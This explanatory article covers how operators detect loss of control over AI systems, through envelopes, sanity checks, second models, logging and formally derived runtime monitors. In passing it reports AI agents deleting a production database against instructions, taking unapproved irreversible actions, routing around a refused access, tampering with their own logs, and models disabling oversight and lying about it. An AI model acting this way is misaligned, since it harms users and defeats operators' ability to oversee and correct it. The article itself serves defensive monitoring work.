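# Detecting loss of control over AI systems

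## What losing control of an AI system means and what a detector must do

Operators have lost control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it acts outside the limits they set and nobody is correcting it. Detecting this is a practical problem for anyone who runs an AI system, whether it sorts medical scans, steers a robot arm or writes and executes code. Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error, rather than following rules an engineer wrote down, so reading the program code will often not reveal the fault. Operators have to find it some other way, and soon enough to act.

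When Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues published *Controllable AI* (2023), European and American guidance called for "trustworthy AI", with requirements such as robustness, transparency and accountability. They doubted that developers would meet these requirements in practice, because competition between firms and between nations favours more powerful systems over more explainable ones. They instead assume that no AI system deserves trust, and ask for means to notice malfunction and regain control, or at least to remove the AI component. They treat explainability as one tool among several rather than a requirement. They would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in a cancer detection system to get it, and they point out that human drivers often cannot explain why they overlooked a car. *Controllable Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up by Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger, also draws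 on the comparison with humans, arguing that people already have ways of coping with opaque human decisions and could treat machines similarly.

According to the 2023 paper, identifying control loss is "straightforward in many cases" if operators can explain the system's decisions or have a formal model of it (a mathematical description exact enough to prove statements about). However, explanations may be unavailable for some algorithms, including reinforcement learning methods that constantly change their model. Sanity checks and a second model are further methods.

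The paper is an editorial that reports no experiments, does not specify which cases it means by "many", and asks others for case studies, so its claim is best read as a hypothesis. The claim could fail because operators cannot get the explanation or the model, as the paper acknowledges in its caveat. It could also fail when they do have one, because operators cannot tell from a complete description of what a system does that it has gone wrong unless someone has also written down what it should do.

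### Senses of the term

The phrase "loss of control" is older than AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveyed definitions and found that in aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flightpath, and in car safety to a vehicle veering off the path its driver wants. Writers on AI use it for anything from a similar deviation to human extinction.

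In the narrowest sense, loss of control means that general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, uses this definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it and bases its emergency response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses slightly different wording, "no clear path to regaining control". An alarm for this kind of loss of control is hard to build because nobody has settled which warning signs precede it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied control-undermining behaviours one at a time, in specific scenarios. It is still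 unclear which combination of these behaviours would indicate an approaching loss of control rather than an isolated test failure.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a much wider definition, under which loss of control means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two definitions with a real case, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The European definition covers this case, but a definition that requires an irrecoverable situation does not, because the people involved easily regained control.

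Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the developer's point of view. They borrow four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy:

- explicit control, where the system follows orders to the letter;
- implicit control, where it interprets orders with common sense;
- intention-based control, where it works from a model of what the person wants;
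- delegated control, where it acts without orders, on an estimate of what people would approve.

Uuk and colleagues consider control lost when implicit or intention-based control fails, that is, when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

They also separate passive from active loss of control, a distinction from the safety report's 2025 edition. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In the active form, the system evades or opposes human oversight. A monitor that watches only the system could miss the passive form entirely, because the failure is in how people oversee the system. For the active form, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the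 quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so the rating doesn't cover the incidents of 2026.

From here on, loss of control means that a system acts outside its intended envelope and its operators are not correcting it. The intended envelope is the set of conditions, actions and outcomes within which the operators intend the system to work. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reason in nearly the same way in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They apply a method from safety-critical engineering in which a controller is meant to keep a system within its safety constraints and loses control when the system leaves them.

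This definition deliberately requires no theory of the system's goals, and it applies while correction is still possible, when an alarm is useful. Both parts of the definition must be met. If an agent strays and its operators immediately reverse the action, the agent has malfunctioned, but the operators have not lost control.

The drawback is that small slips and catastrophes share one name, and Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions invite false alarms. They instead grade events by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but remains containable, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the main example. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss at roughly 1.4 billion dollars of economic damage,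 adapted from a threshold in a US national risk assessment, and say that the boundaries are not exact.

### Where detection sits in the control loop

Engineers describe control as a loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an office thermostat. Someone sets a goal, such as keeping the room within two degrees of 20°C. The heater acts on the room, a thermometer measures the result, and the thermostat compares the reading with the goal. If the room is too cold, the thermostat corrects this by turning up the heat, and the loop repeats.

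Control involves a goal, an action, a measurement, a comparison and a correction, and detection covers the measurement and the comparison. Chin and colleagues cite a scheme from management theory in which the "detector" only measures, an "assessor" compares the measurement with a standard, an "effector" changes behaviour and a communications network carries information between them. In the literature on AI failures, and in what follows, a detector is any method that raises an alarm when a system appears to have left its intended envelope, so it does the assessor's work as well. It does not do the effector's work, and someone still has to act on the alarm to correct the system.

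An AI system usually has two loops, one inside the other. A coding agent (a language model that can run commands) runs the inner loop by reading files, issuing commands and reading the results. The operators run the outer loop. Their goal might be to get a bug fixed without any change to the production database. They measure by logging the agent's commands, compare each command with a list of what the agent may touch, and correct by blocking the command or withdrawing access. Loss of control is a failure of the outer loop, and it can happen while the inner loop is working well towards the wrong goal.

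The outer loop can break at the measurement, as in Chin and colleagues' example of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. It can also break at the comparison even when the measurements are good, in which case better sensors would not help. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a hazard analysis that identified about 250 ways for control to fail and condensed them to about 30. In one, the controller observes the system's behaviour accurately, but its idea of a threat leaves out the kind of harm that is occurring. In another, a good record has made the controller so confident that it no longer scrutinises the outputs.

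### Hits, misses and delay

Each case has four possible outcomes, since the system either has or hasn't left its envelope and the alarm either does or doesn't sound. Suppose operators review 10,010 runs of an agent, and the agent left its envelope in 10 of them. These figures are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope (10 runs) | Hit: 9 | Miss: 1 |
| Inside the envelope (10,000 runs) | False alarm: 100 | Correct silence: 9,900 |

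Recall is the share of real departures that the detector flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal runs that it flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Even with these rates, only 9 of the 109 alarms the operators received, about 8%, were real. Because real departures are rare, even a small false alarm rate across many normal runs produces many more false alarms than real ones.

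A 1% false alarm rate means something very different depending on whether a case is a whole run or a single action. If an agent takes 200 normal actions in a run and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Neither rate accounts for detection delay, which is the time, or the number of decisions, between the start of a fault and the alarm. For the alarm to prevent harm, this delay plus the time operators need to respond must be shorter than the time the fault takes to do damage. A reviewer who reads every log each evening might have perfect recall and still be too late to stop an agent that deletes a database ten commands after a fault begins. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be especially difficult with AI, because the machine and the human controller can work at very different speeds.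 One remedy is a runtime monitor, a detector that runs alongside the system and checks each step as it happens.

### Reinforcement learning in one small example

The caveat in *Controllable AI* singles out reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a training program adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin.

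The reward is a number, perhaps 1 when the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. It is usually a neural network, which here might take in the current screen and give a probability for each possible move. After a batch of games, the training program adjusts the network's weights slightly to make moves that led to reward more likely. It occasionally saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints from the same training run can play quite differently.

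During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin. The training rewards could not have revealed this fault, because going to that place and going to the coin had earned the same reward. The reward was correct, but the agent generalised wrongly from it. In reward hacking, by contrast, a model earns a high score through a shortcut its designers did not intend. This agent would be reward hacking if it exploited a bug that counted one coin many times.

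The example also shows that the caveat conflates being trained by reinforcement learning with continuing to learn during use. Once developers freeze a checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning policy and deploy it, it is as fixed as any other network, and they can study it for as long as they like. The problem Kieseberg and colleagues describe arises when training continues during use, so that the system someone tested yesterday is no longer the one running today.

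### What a detector can look at

Outward behaviour is the most obvious signal. Without access to the network's insides, the operators can record traces, the sequences of the agent's observations and actions, and check how often they end with the coin. But this reveals the fault only after it has had an effect, and only if somebody moves the coin. With language models, good behaviour under test is also weaker evidence than it appears. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models have begun to show reliable instances of situational awareness, which includes telling a test from real use and can lead to different outputs in each.

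A formal model supplies an exact standard to compare the trace with, but it doesn't change how the trace is measured. For the coin agent, this standard might be a specification, a machine-checkable rule such as "whenever a coin is within reach, the distance to it shrinks within twenty moves". The faulty agent breaks that rule, and a program can flag it immediately. If the author had instead written "reach the far end of the level", because the coin had always been there, the same agent would have passed.

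Explanations aim to show how a system reached a decision. One common kind, attribution, scores how much each input contributed to a single choice. If the pixels that show the coin score close to zero while the agent is heading for it, something is wrong, and in principle an operator could find out before anyone moves the coin. This makes the 2023 claim attractive, but it depends on the score accurately reflecting what the network computes. Explanations in words can also be false. In laboratory experiments that the safety report cites, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and gave untrue accounts of what they had done when researchers confronted them.

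## Setting the limits: written rules, sanity checks and a second model

Whatever signal a detector uses, someone must first decide which readings count as wrong. Operators can define the intended behavior by specifying the conditions in which the system may work, limits on its outputs, what it may access or change, or the results it should produce over weeks. Most systems need several of these specifications because each leaves gaps, and different people usually have the knowledge needed to write them.

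### Four ways to write the envelope

Makers of automated cars start with operating conditions, the roads, speeds, weather and light in which they designed the car to drive itself. They call these the operational design domain. A domain might cover motorways in daylight, below 100 km/h and without snow. The developers have to write it, since they know what they designed and tested for, and the car then needs sensors that can recognise snow. For the coin-collecting agent, checking the condition "the coin is where it was in training" would have raised an alarm before the agent moved. But a developer who hadn't noticed that the coin never moved during training would not have thought to write that condition. Operating conditions also don't catch faulty behaviour inside the domain, such as a car braking for no reason on a dry, sunny motorway.

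Hard limits apply to an AI system's outputs. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a learned controller that ran the chillers (water-cooling machines) at two large sites. One limit kept each chiller's temperature setting between 40 and 52°F. A program can enforce that limit with certainty because it can check the setting before the equipment receives it. Limits on results are more difficult to enforce. If the water in the supply pipe must stay at or below 45°F, the controller has to predict whether an action will break the limit later, and a change in the weather may make that prediction wrong.

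The controller had to stay within 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, which the engineers drew up with the facility managers. The managers could easily tell whether a situation was wrong, but they found it very difficult to list every limit in advance. One temperature limit was a nested formula involving six other quantities. Some limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action, and some were so tight that the building's ordinary controller broke them too. Even with a correct list, a controller can make a poor choice that breaks none of the limits.

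A software agent acts through accounts, files and tools, so its limits should list which of these it may use and for what purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, advises organisations to give agents only the permissions that their approved tasks require. The owner of each system has to write this list, because users cannot authorise access to systems they don't own. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had asked for a booking but had approved neither step.

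Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He expects monitoring to miss agents that use a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended. An agent's scope can also grow gradually, as it gains tools and nobody reassesses whether the original task still needs them. Arora also cites an OpenAI agent that was refused access to Australia's Medicare website and then tried another route. Operators need a rule about sequences of actions to flag that pattern, because each request might look harmless alone.

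The business owner writes the expected outcomes over time, and checking them requires a fair comparison. Luo and colleagues tested whether their learned controller saved energy. Because energy use depends heavily on the weather and on how many people are in the building, they alternated days between the learned controller and the ordinary one, discarded two hours of data after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. This took three months at each site. Checking an outcome limit is therefore slow, and averages can hide harm, since a building that overheats for one afternoon may still have a good quarterly figure. The gym assistant would have passed an outcome check if the only expected outcome was a booked class.

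### Sanity checks

Operators can often recognise an impossible result even when they cannot follow how the system reached it. Kieseberg and colleagues call such tests sanity checks. Their trivial example is a system that finds testicular cancer in a biological woman, which is certainly wrong. A less trivial one is traffic in a telecommunications network, which varies with the day of the week, holidays and events. Suppose a network normally carries 80 to 100 units of traffic on a Tuesday morning and 30 to 40 on a Sunday. A forecast of 35 is plausible for Sunday. For Tuesday it is a reason to investigate but not proof of an error, because that Tuesday may be a public holiday.

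Industrial operators already use such checks on sensors. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose readings were physically implausible, jumped suddenly, stuck at one value or were in different units from the written limits. Automatic checks caught many of these problems while the controller was running. Others emerged only when engineers watched the controller closely, or after the building's control system had shut it out.

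A sanity check can also test a relationship between two quantities. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) gives the rule that a greater heat load should never reduce cooling power. Luo and colleagues built a few dozen checks of this type after discovering that their model completely ignored the controller's actions. Their usual accuracy score had not revealed this fault because the model still predicted energy use well. The historical data came from a rule-based controller that rarely varied its actions, so weather and load were enough for a good prediction. But the learned controller chose actions by comparing their predicted effects, which it could not do with a model that ignored actions.

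To expose the fault, the engineers chose a moment when two chillers were running, changed the input to one chiller and left everything else the same. In early versions of the model, the prediction did not change. The engineers made the average score across these tests their main criterion for deploying a new model, and they accepted worse accuracy to improve that score.

These rules must specify when they apply. Two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a unit of cooling), but less at 800 tons. A fixed rule that fewer chillers save energy would therefore have flagged correct decisions whenever demand was high. Sanity checks also can't catch errors that look plausible, such as a wrong diagnosis of a disease the patient could well have had.

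### A corrective second model

Kieseberg and colleagues regard sanity checks as rather static. They suggest extending them by training a second, corrective model on a different data set and using its answers to set the bounds. The second data set should largely duplicate the information in the first, but it can be smaller or use simpler features.

In a cooling plant, the main model might read 50 measurements while the second estimates power use from outdoor temperature and building load alone. If the second model predicts 400 kilowatts and is typically off by 30, the operators might accept anything from 340 to 460 from the main model and investigate the rest. Unlike a fixed limit, this band changes with the weather. (The figures are invented, and Kieseberg and colleagues give no worked design.) If the operators narrow the band, they will catch more real faults but also get more false alarms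 from the simpler model's errors. An alarm shows only that the two models disagree, so someone still has to find out which one is at fault.

The second model helps only if it is right when the main model is wrong. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, and the second model can expose nine in ten of the main model's errors. If the errors are correlated, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

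P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always coincide.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Main model's errors where the second model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The table's two middle values have some basis in measurement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These correlations are for errors in probability forecasts rather than yes-or-no mistakes, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the table's values.

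When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so comparing them raises no alarm. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

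Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. All three studies tested existing language models, and none tested a second model deliberately trained on different data. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but they don't show how well the corrective model would work in a cooling plant.

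Shared instruments can cause the same problem. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, the 45°F limit on supply water was checked with a sensor in the common pipe, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, because the pipe sensor then read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the pipe sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was 2°F over the limit, and any second model that learned from the pipe sensor's records would have missed this too.

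### Google's data-centre cooling

An earlier cooling system at Google's data centres combined written limits with a fallback. In 2016, Google and DeepMind, its London AI laboratory, built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who decided whether to apply them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) put the savings at around 40% of cooling energy. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly.

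Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It then checked the best actions against safety limits set by the data-centre operators. The local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, with the ordinary rule-based controls as backup. Operators could also switch to those controls at any time.

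The system also discarded actions about which its predictions were uncertain. Gamble and Gao do not explain how it calculated uncertainty, but they describe its algorithm as similar to that of Luo and colleagues, who trained ten networks with the same design and different random starting weights and used the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. The controller added that spread to the average prediction before comparing it with the limit. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.5°F, a spread of 0.3 would allow the action and a spread of 0.8 would exclude it. This method guards against unfamiliar conditions better than against bad records, because all ten networks learned from the same data and a miscalibrated sensor would skew all their predictions.

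Gamble and Gao reported that energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, compared with the period before AI control. They had deliberately kept the system within narrow operating boundaries, which reduced the savings somewhat. They do not report how often the checks stopped an action or whether any fault got past the checks, so their account describes the design but gives no recall or false alarm rate.

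Outsiders have doubted the evidence. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim from 2016 for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source establishing it. However, Luo and colleagues, many of them DeepMind or Google staff, present their own reinforcement learning as a continuation of that work.

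Their trials saved about 9% of energy at a university and 13% at a mixed-use building. The ordinary controller took over automatically if the learned one broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. The engineers also regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, in effect using the ordinary controller's rules as a second model. Several times this revealed a mistake in the written limits, which had barred the learned controller from a sensible action that the ordinary one had taken. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes making this comparison before handing over any control, by running a new controller in "shadow mode", where operators log its decisions without carrying them out.

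Jim Gao, co-author of the 2018 announcement, later co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI for cooling. In March 2026, Phaidra (2026) announced that a reinforcement-learning agent was sending commands to liquid-cooling equipment in working data centres. By the company's own figures, the agent cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%. By contrast, Salivio (2026) reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that Phaidra's assistant for the operator Aligned is read-only, so it can look for irregularities and advise staff but cannot change settings.

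### What to log

Operators can repeat these checks after the event only if they recorded, for each decision, the inputs, the action, the model version and the version of the data it learned from. Kieseberg and colleagues say that detecting control loss requires knowing which decisions the AI made and where other processes interfered. They also want operators to be able to find out which data the system had used at the time of a decision.

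The cooling trials show why each item matters. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so the log must show which day's version made each decision. The building's control system could change an action before passing it to the equipment, so the log needs both the recommended action and the executed one. The engineers also relaxed some limits during the trials, and technicians recalibrated sensors, which made readings jump. Without dated records of both, a later reviewer could mistake a permitted action for a violation, or a recalibration for a fault. Keeping all these versions matched to each other takes extra work when the model changes daily.

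Operators should also store a software agent's logs where the agent has no permission to write, so that it can't easily alter them. Arora told The Indian Express that about one in five of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face had tried to tamper with their own activity records. Operators also need to be able to search the logs. OpenAI's review of its recent agent incidents covers 50 petabytes of data and reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day.

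## Comparing a machine with a mathematical model of its behaviour

The second model in the cooling-plant example learned what to expect from past records. When engineers know the physics of a machine, they can instead calculate what it should do next and compare the result with what it actually does. Kieseberg and colleagues expected this kind of formal model to make detection straightforward.

### Residuals

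Control engineers call the difference between measured and predicted output a residual, and they have used residuals to detect faults since the 1970s. For example, if a robot moving at 2 m/s brakes at 2 m/s², its predicted speed after 0.1 seconds is 2 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8 m/s. If the speed sensor reads 1.95 m/s, the residual is 0.15 m/s.

Whether a residual of 0.15 m/s is enough for an alarm depends on the sensor. Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s. The prediction starts from one reading and the engineers compare it with another, so a robot without a fault can produce a residual of up to 0.1 m/s, and 0.15 m/s means there is a fault. With a cheaper sensor that can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, a robot without a fault can produce a residual of up to 0.2 m/s, so 0.15 m/s could be sensor error alone. If the next reading is 1.90 m/s, however, the residual over both steps is 0.30 m/s,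 which is too large to be sensor error alone. The cheaper sensor has delayed the alarm by a tenth of a second, during which the robot travels another 19 cm.

The choice of measurement also matters. If the engineers watched distance instead of speed, the weak brakes would put the robot only 7.5 mm ahead of its predicted position after 0.1 seconds. After half a second the gap would be an obvious 19 cm, but by then the robot would have covered 94 cm.

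Engineers can't tell from a residual alone whether a fault is dangerous. Weak brakes, for example, are far more dangerous just in front of a wall than in an empty hall. Residuals also don't reveal bad decisions, because a robot that accelerates into a wall exactly as its software commanded has a residual of zero.

### From a safety proof to a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) deals with both problems by deriving the checks from a proof that the machine is safe. The method is for machines such as cars, trains and robots, in which software controls something physical. It has four steps.

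The engineers start by modelling the machine and its surroundings as a loop. In each pass the controller makes a choice, and equations of motion describe what happens until the next choice. The example robot may always brake, at b = 2 m/s², and may accelerate, at A = 1 m/s², if it has enough room. Its speed and its distance from the wall then change for at most T = 0.1 seconds before the next choice. The model does not specify which permitted choice the controller makes or why, so one proof covers every controller that keeps to the permitted choices, including a neural network that nobody can explain.

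Next they prove that the robot never reaches the wall. The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that the distance to the wall exceeds the braking distance v²/(2b), which is 1 m at 2 m/s. Braking preserves it, because the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. Accelerating preserves it only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

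d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers while accelerating until the next decision. The last is the braking distance from the higher speed it will then have. At 2 m/s the sum is 0.2 + 0.005 + 1.1025, or about 1.31 m.

The third step turns the model into checks that a computer can run quickly. A theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs, starts by asking whether the model could have produced two successive sets of readings. It works through the model piece by piece, replacing the equations of motion with their solutions, until only arithmetic remains. It discards the conditions that always hold, and the remaining ones, which depend on the actual readings, become the monitor. This happens before the machine runs, so during operation the monitor only has to put the readings into a formula.

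The last step is to check these conditions at every decision. For the example robot they amount to two monitors, where a is the chosen acceleration, t is the time since the last check and a plus sign marks the newer reading:

- The controller monitor requires that a = −b, or that a = A and d satisfies the inequality above.
- The model monitor requires that v⁺ = v + at, that d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2, and that t is no more than T.

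The limit on t detects software that runs late. The two equations are residual checks, which compare the measured speed and distance with the predicted values.

The controller monitor acts before a command reaches the motors. Suppose the robot is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s and its software asks to accelerate. The robot would need 1.31 m to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then stop, so the monitor discards the command and applies the brakes, and the robot stops 20 cm short of the wall. If it had accelerated for 0.1 seconds, it would have been 0.995 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s, with a braking distance of 1.10 m, and would have hit the wall.

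*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains why monitoring the safety property itself fails for physical machines. Ordinary software can sometimes suspend itself when it breaks a critical rule and then try something else, but a car can't undo a collision. A monitor that checked whether the robot was touching the wall would raise the alarm only on impact. Checking the invariant would also be too late, since a robot closer to the wall than its braking distance can no longer stop in time. The controller monitor intervenes earlier because its condition covers the time until the next decision.

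### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Now suppose the software works correctly but the brakes are faulty. The robot is again 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and it brakes. The controller monitor does not fire, because braking is always allowed. After 0.1 seconds the speed should be 1.8 m/s but is 1.95 m/s, so the model monitor must fire. The real deceleration is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 2 m/s takes 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 m instead of 1 m.

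The monitor detects the fault after a single decision, but the robot still hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s unless it can steer away or has a second set of brakes, because its fallback relies on the brakes that failed. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can recover from bad control choices, because it replaces them before they take effect. Their corresponding result for physical deviations assumes that the fallback steps in at the start of the deviation and that the machine then follows the model again. In practice, a monitor can detect a physical deviation only from its effects.

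For this reason, the 2016 method includes a third monitor, called the prediction monitor. Before a command takes effect, this monitor checks whether any deviation from the model, up to a size the engineers must choose in advance, could make the machine unsafe by the next decision. Mitsch and Platzer state that no method can guarantee safety if the real machine may differ from the model without limit.

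To cover brakes that stay weak, the engineers also have to build the weakness into the model. In this example they can enter a lower value for b, because the proof holds for any positive value. The robot then needs more room before it may accelerate while travelling at 2 m/s.

| Weakest braking allowed for | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | 1.31 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.68 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 2.41 m |
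| 0.5 m/s² | 4.62 m |

A robot that allowed for the fault in this example would need more than three times as much clear floor space, and would move slowly in most offices.

A monitor must allow for some difference between the machine and the model, because real clocks drift and real sensors are noisy. If it required exact equality, it would often send the machine into its fallback. Mitsch and Platzer show how to include such errors, using a water tank whose level sensor, clock and valves are all slightly inaccurate. They put a bound on each error into the model before proving it safe. This is an advantage over choosing a residual threshold by judgement, because the proof covers any deviation small enough to pass the monitor. Engineers can therefore reduce false alarms without letting dangerous faults through, provided that their bounds are right.

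As with the corrective second model, an alarm doesn't identify the cause. Worn brake pads, a wet floor or a faulty speed sensor could each produce the reading of 1.95 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model if alarms are frequent, since it then probably describes reality poorly.

When the monitor runs as code, rounding errors could change its result. Mitsch and Platzer handle this by calculating with ranges that are sure to contain the true value, which makes the monitor slightly stricter. A later tool, VeriPhy, extends the proof to the program that runs on the machine. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, one theorem prover checks the safety of the model and another checks the range arithmetic.

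The evidence in the 2016 paper is mostly about whether engineers can produce such monitors. Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to five existing models: a water tank, adaptive cruise control, a speed limiter, the European train control system and a ground robot. The safety proof took 38 steps for the tank and 3,350 for the robot. They also simulated the tank with an unsafe controller and a small physical deviation. Together, these would have broken the safety limit without the monitors' corrections. These results don't measure how many faults the monitors would catch in machines in everyday use.

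### The ground-robot study

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) analyses a much fuller version of the braking example. Its robot drives in curves and navigates with a common method, the dynamic window algorithm. The algorithm discards every combination of speed and turning rate from which the robot couldn't stop in time, then picks the remaining one that makes the most progress. The paper proves that every remaining combination is safe, not only the one the robot picks.

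They first had to decide what "safe" means, because no robot can prevent a person from walking into it. Their definitions require different amounts of room. The distances below were calculated with their formulas for the example robot moving at 2 m/s. In the last two rows, obstacles can move at up to 1 m/s. The last row also assumes that an obstacle takes 0.5 seconds to react and can brake at 1 m/s².

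| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits a stationary obstacle | 1.31 m |
| Passive | It is never moving when a collision happens | 2.46 m |
| Passive friendly | It also leaves moving obstacles room to stop | 3.46 m |

A robot with only passive safety could stop directly in front of a cyclist who has no room to brake, and the resulting crash would not contradict the proof. If the operators' intended envelope rules out that crash, they have proved the wrong property, and a monitor derived from the proof will not flag the crash. A fourth definition, passive orientation safety, covers robots that can't see all around them and makes the robot responsible only for the area it can observe.

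Mitsch and colleagues proved all four kinds of safety with a theorem prover. About 85% of the proof steps were automatic, but people had to supply the invariants. They also proved that the robot can reach a waypoint or cross an intersection, because a robot could meet the safety requirements by never moving. For the intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving, because a parked one could block the way forever.

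Their formulas also show how fast a robot may go. One robot, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a check every 0.05 seconds, may drive at 1.48 m/s when the nearest stationary obstacle is 1.25 m away. If obstacles can move at up to 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.77 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, the limits are 0.61 and 0.12 m/s. Another design, with obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s, could not go through the doorway at all. (The study's list of safe distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones, which does not match its own formula. Some of its listed speeds for moving obstacles don't match the formula either, but the ones given here do.)

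Further terms account for imperfect hardware. If the robot's estimate of its own position may be off by 10 cm, the required distance grows by 10 cm. An error in speed has a larger effect because braking distance depends on speed squared. If the example robot's speed reading may be 0.1 m/s too low, the robot needs 1.43 m of clearance instead of 1.31 m before accelerating towards the wall. Mitsch and colleagues did not cover errors in measuring the distance to obstacles, leaving them for future work.

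They then derived a controller monitor from the model with moving obstacles. It checks the robot's own commands and compares each obstacle's speed with the maximum assumed in the proof. If the engineers assumed 1 m/s and someone runs past at 3 m/s, the monitor reports that the robot is outside the conditions for which it was proved safe, even though the robot's commands were correct. The study reports proofs and calculated distances but no trials on a physical robot, so it gives no recall or false alarm rate.

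### Where the guarantee stops

Mitsch and Platzer write that if the real system doesn't fit the model, "all bets are off". Their monitors detect a poor fit only in quantities that the model includes and the sensors measure. Suppose a glass door stands between the robot and the wall, and the distance sensor doesn't detect the glass. The robot's speed and its distance from the wall both change as predicted, so neither monitor raises an alarm before the robot hits the door.

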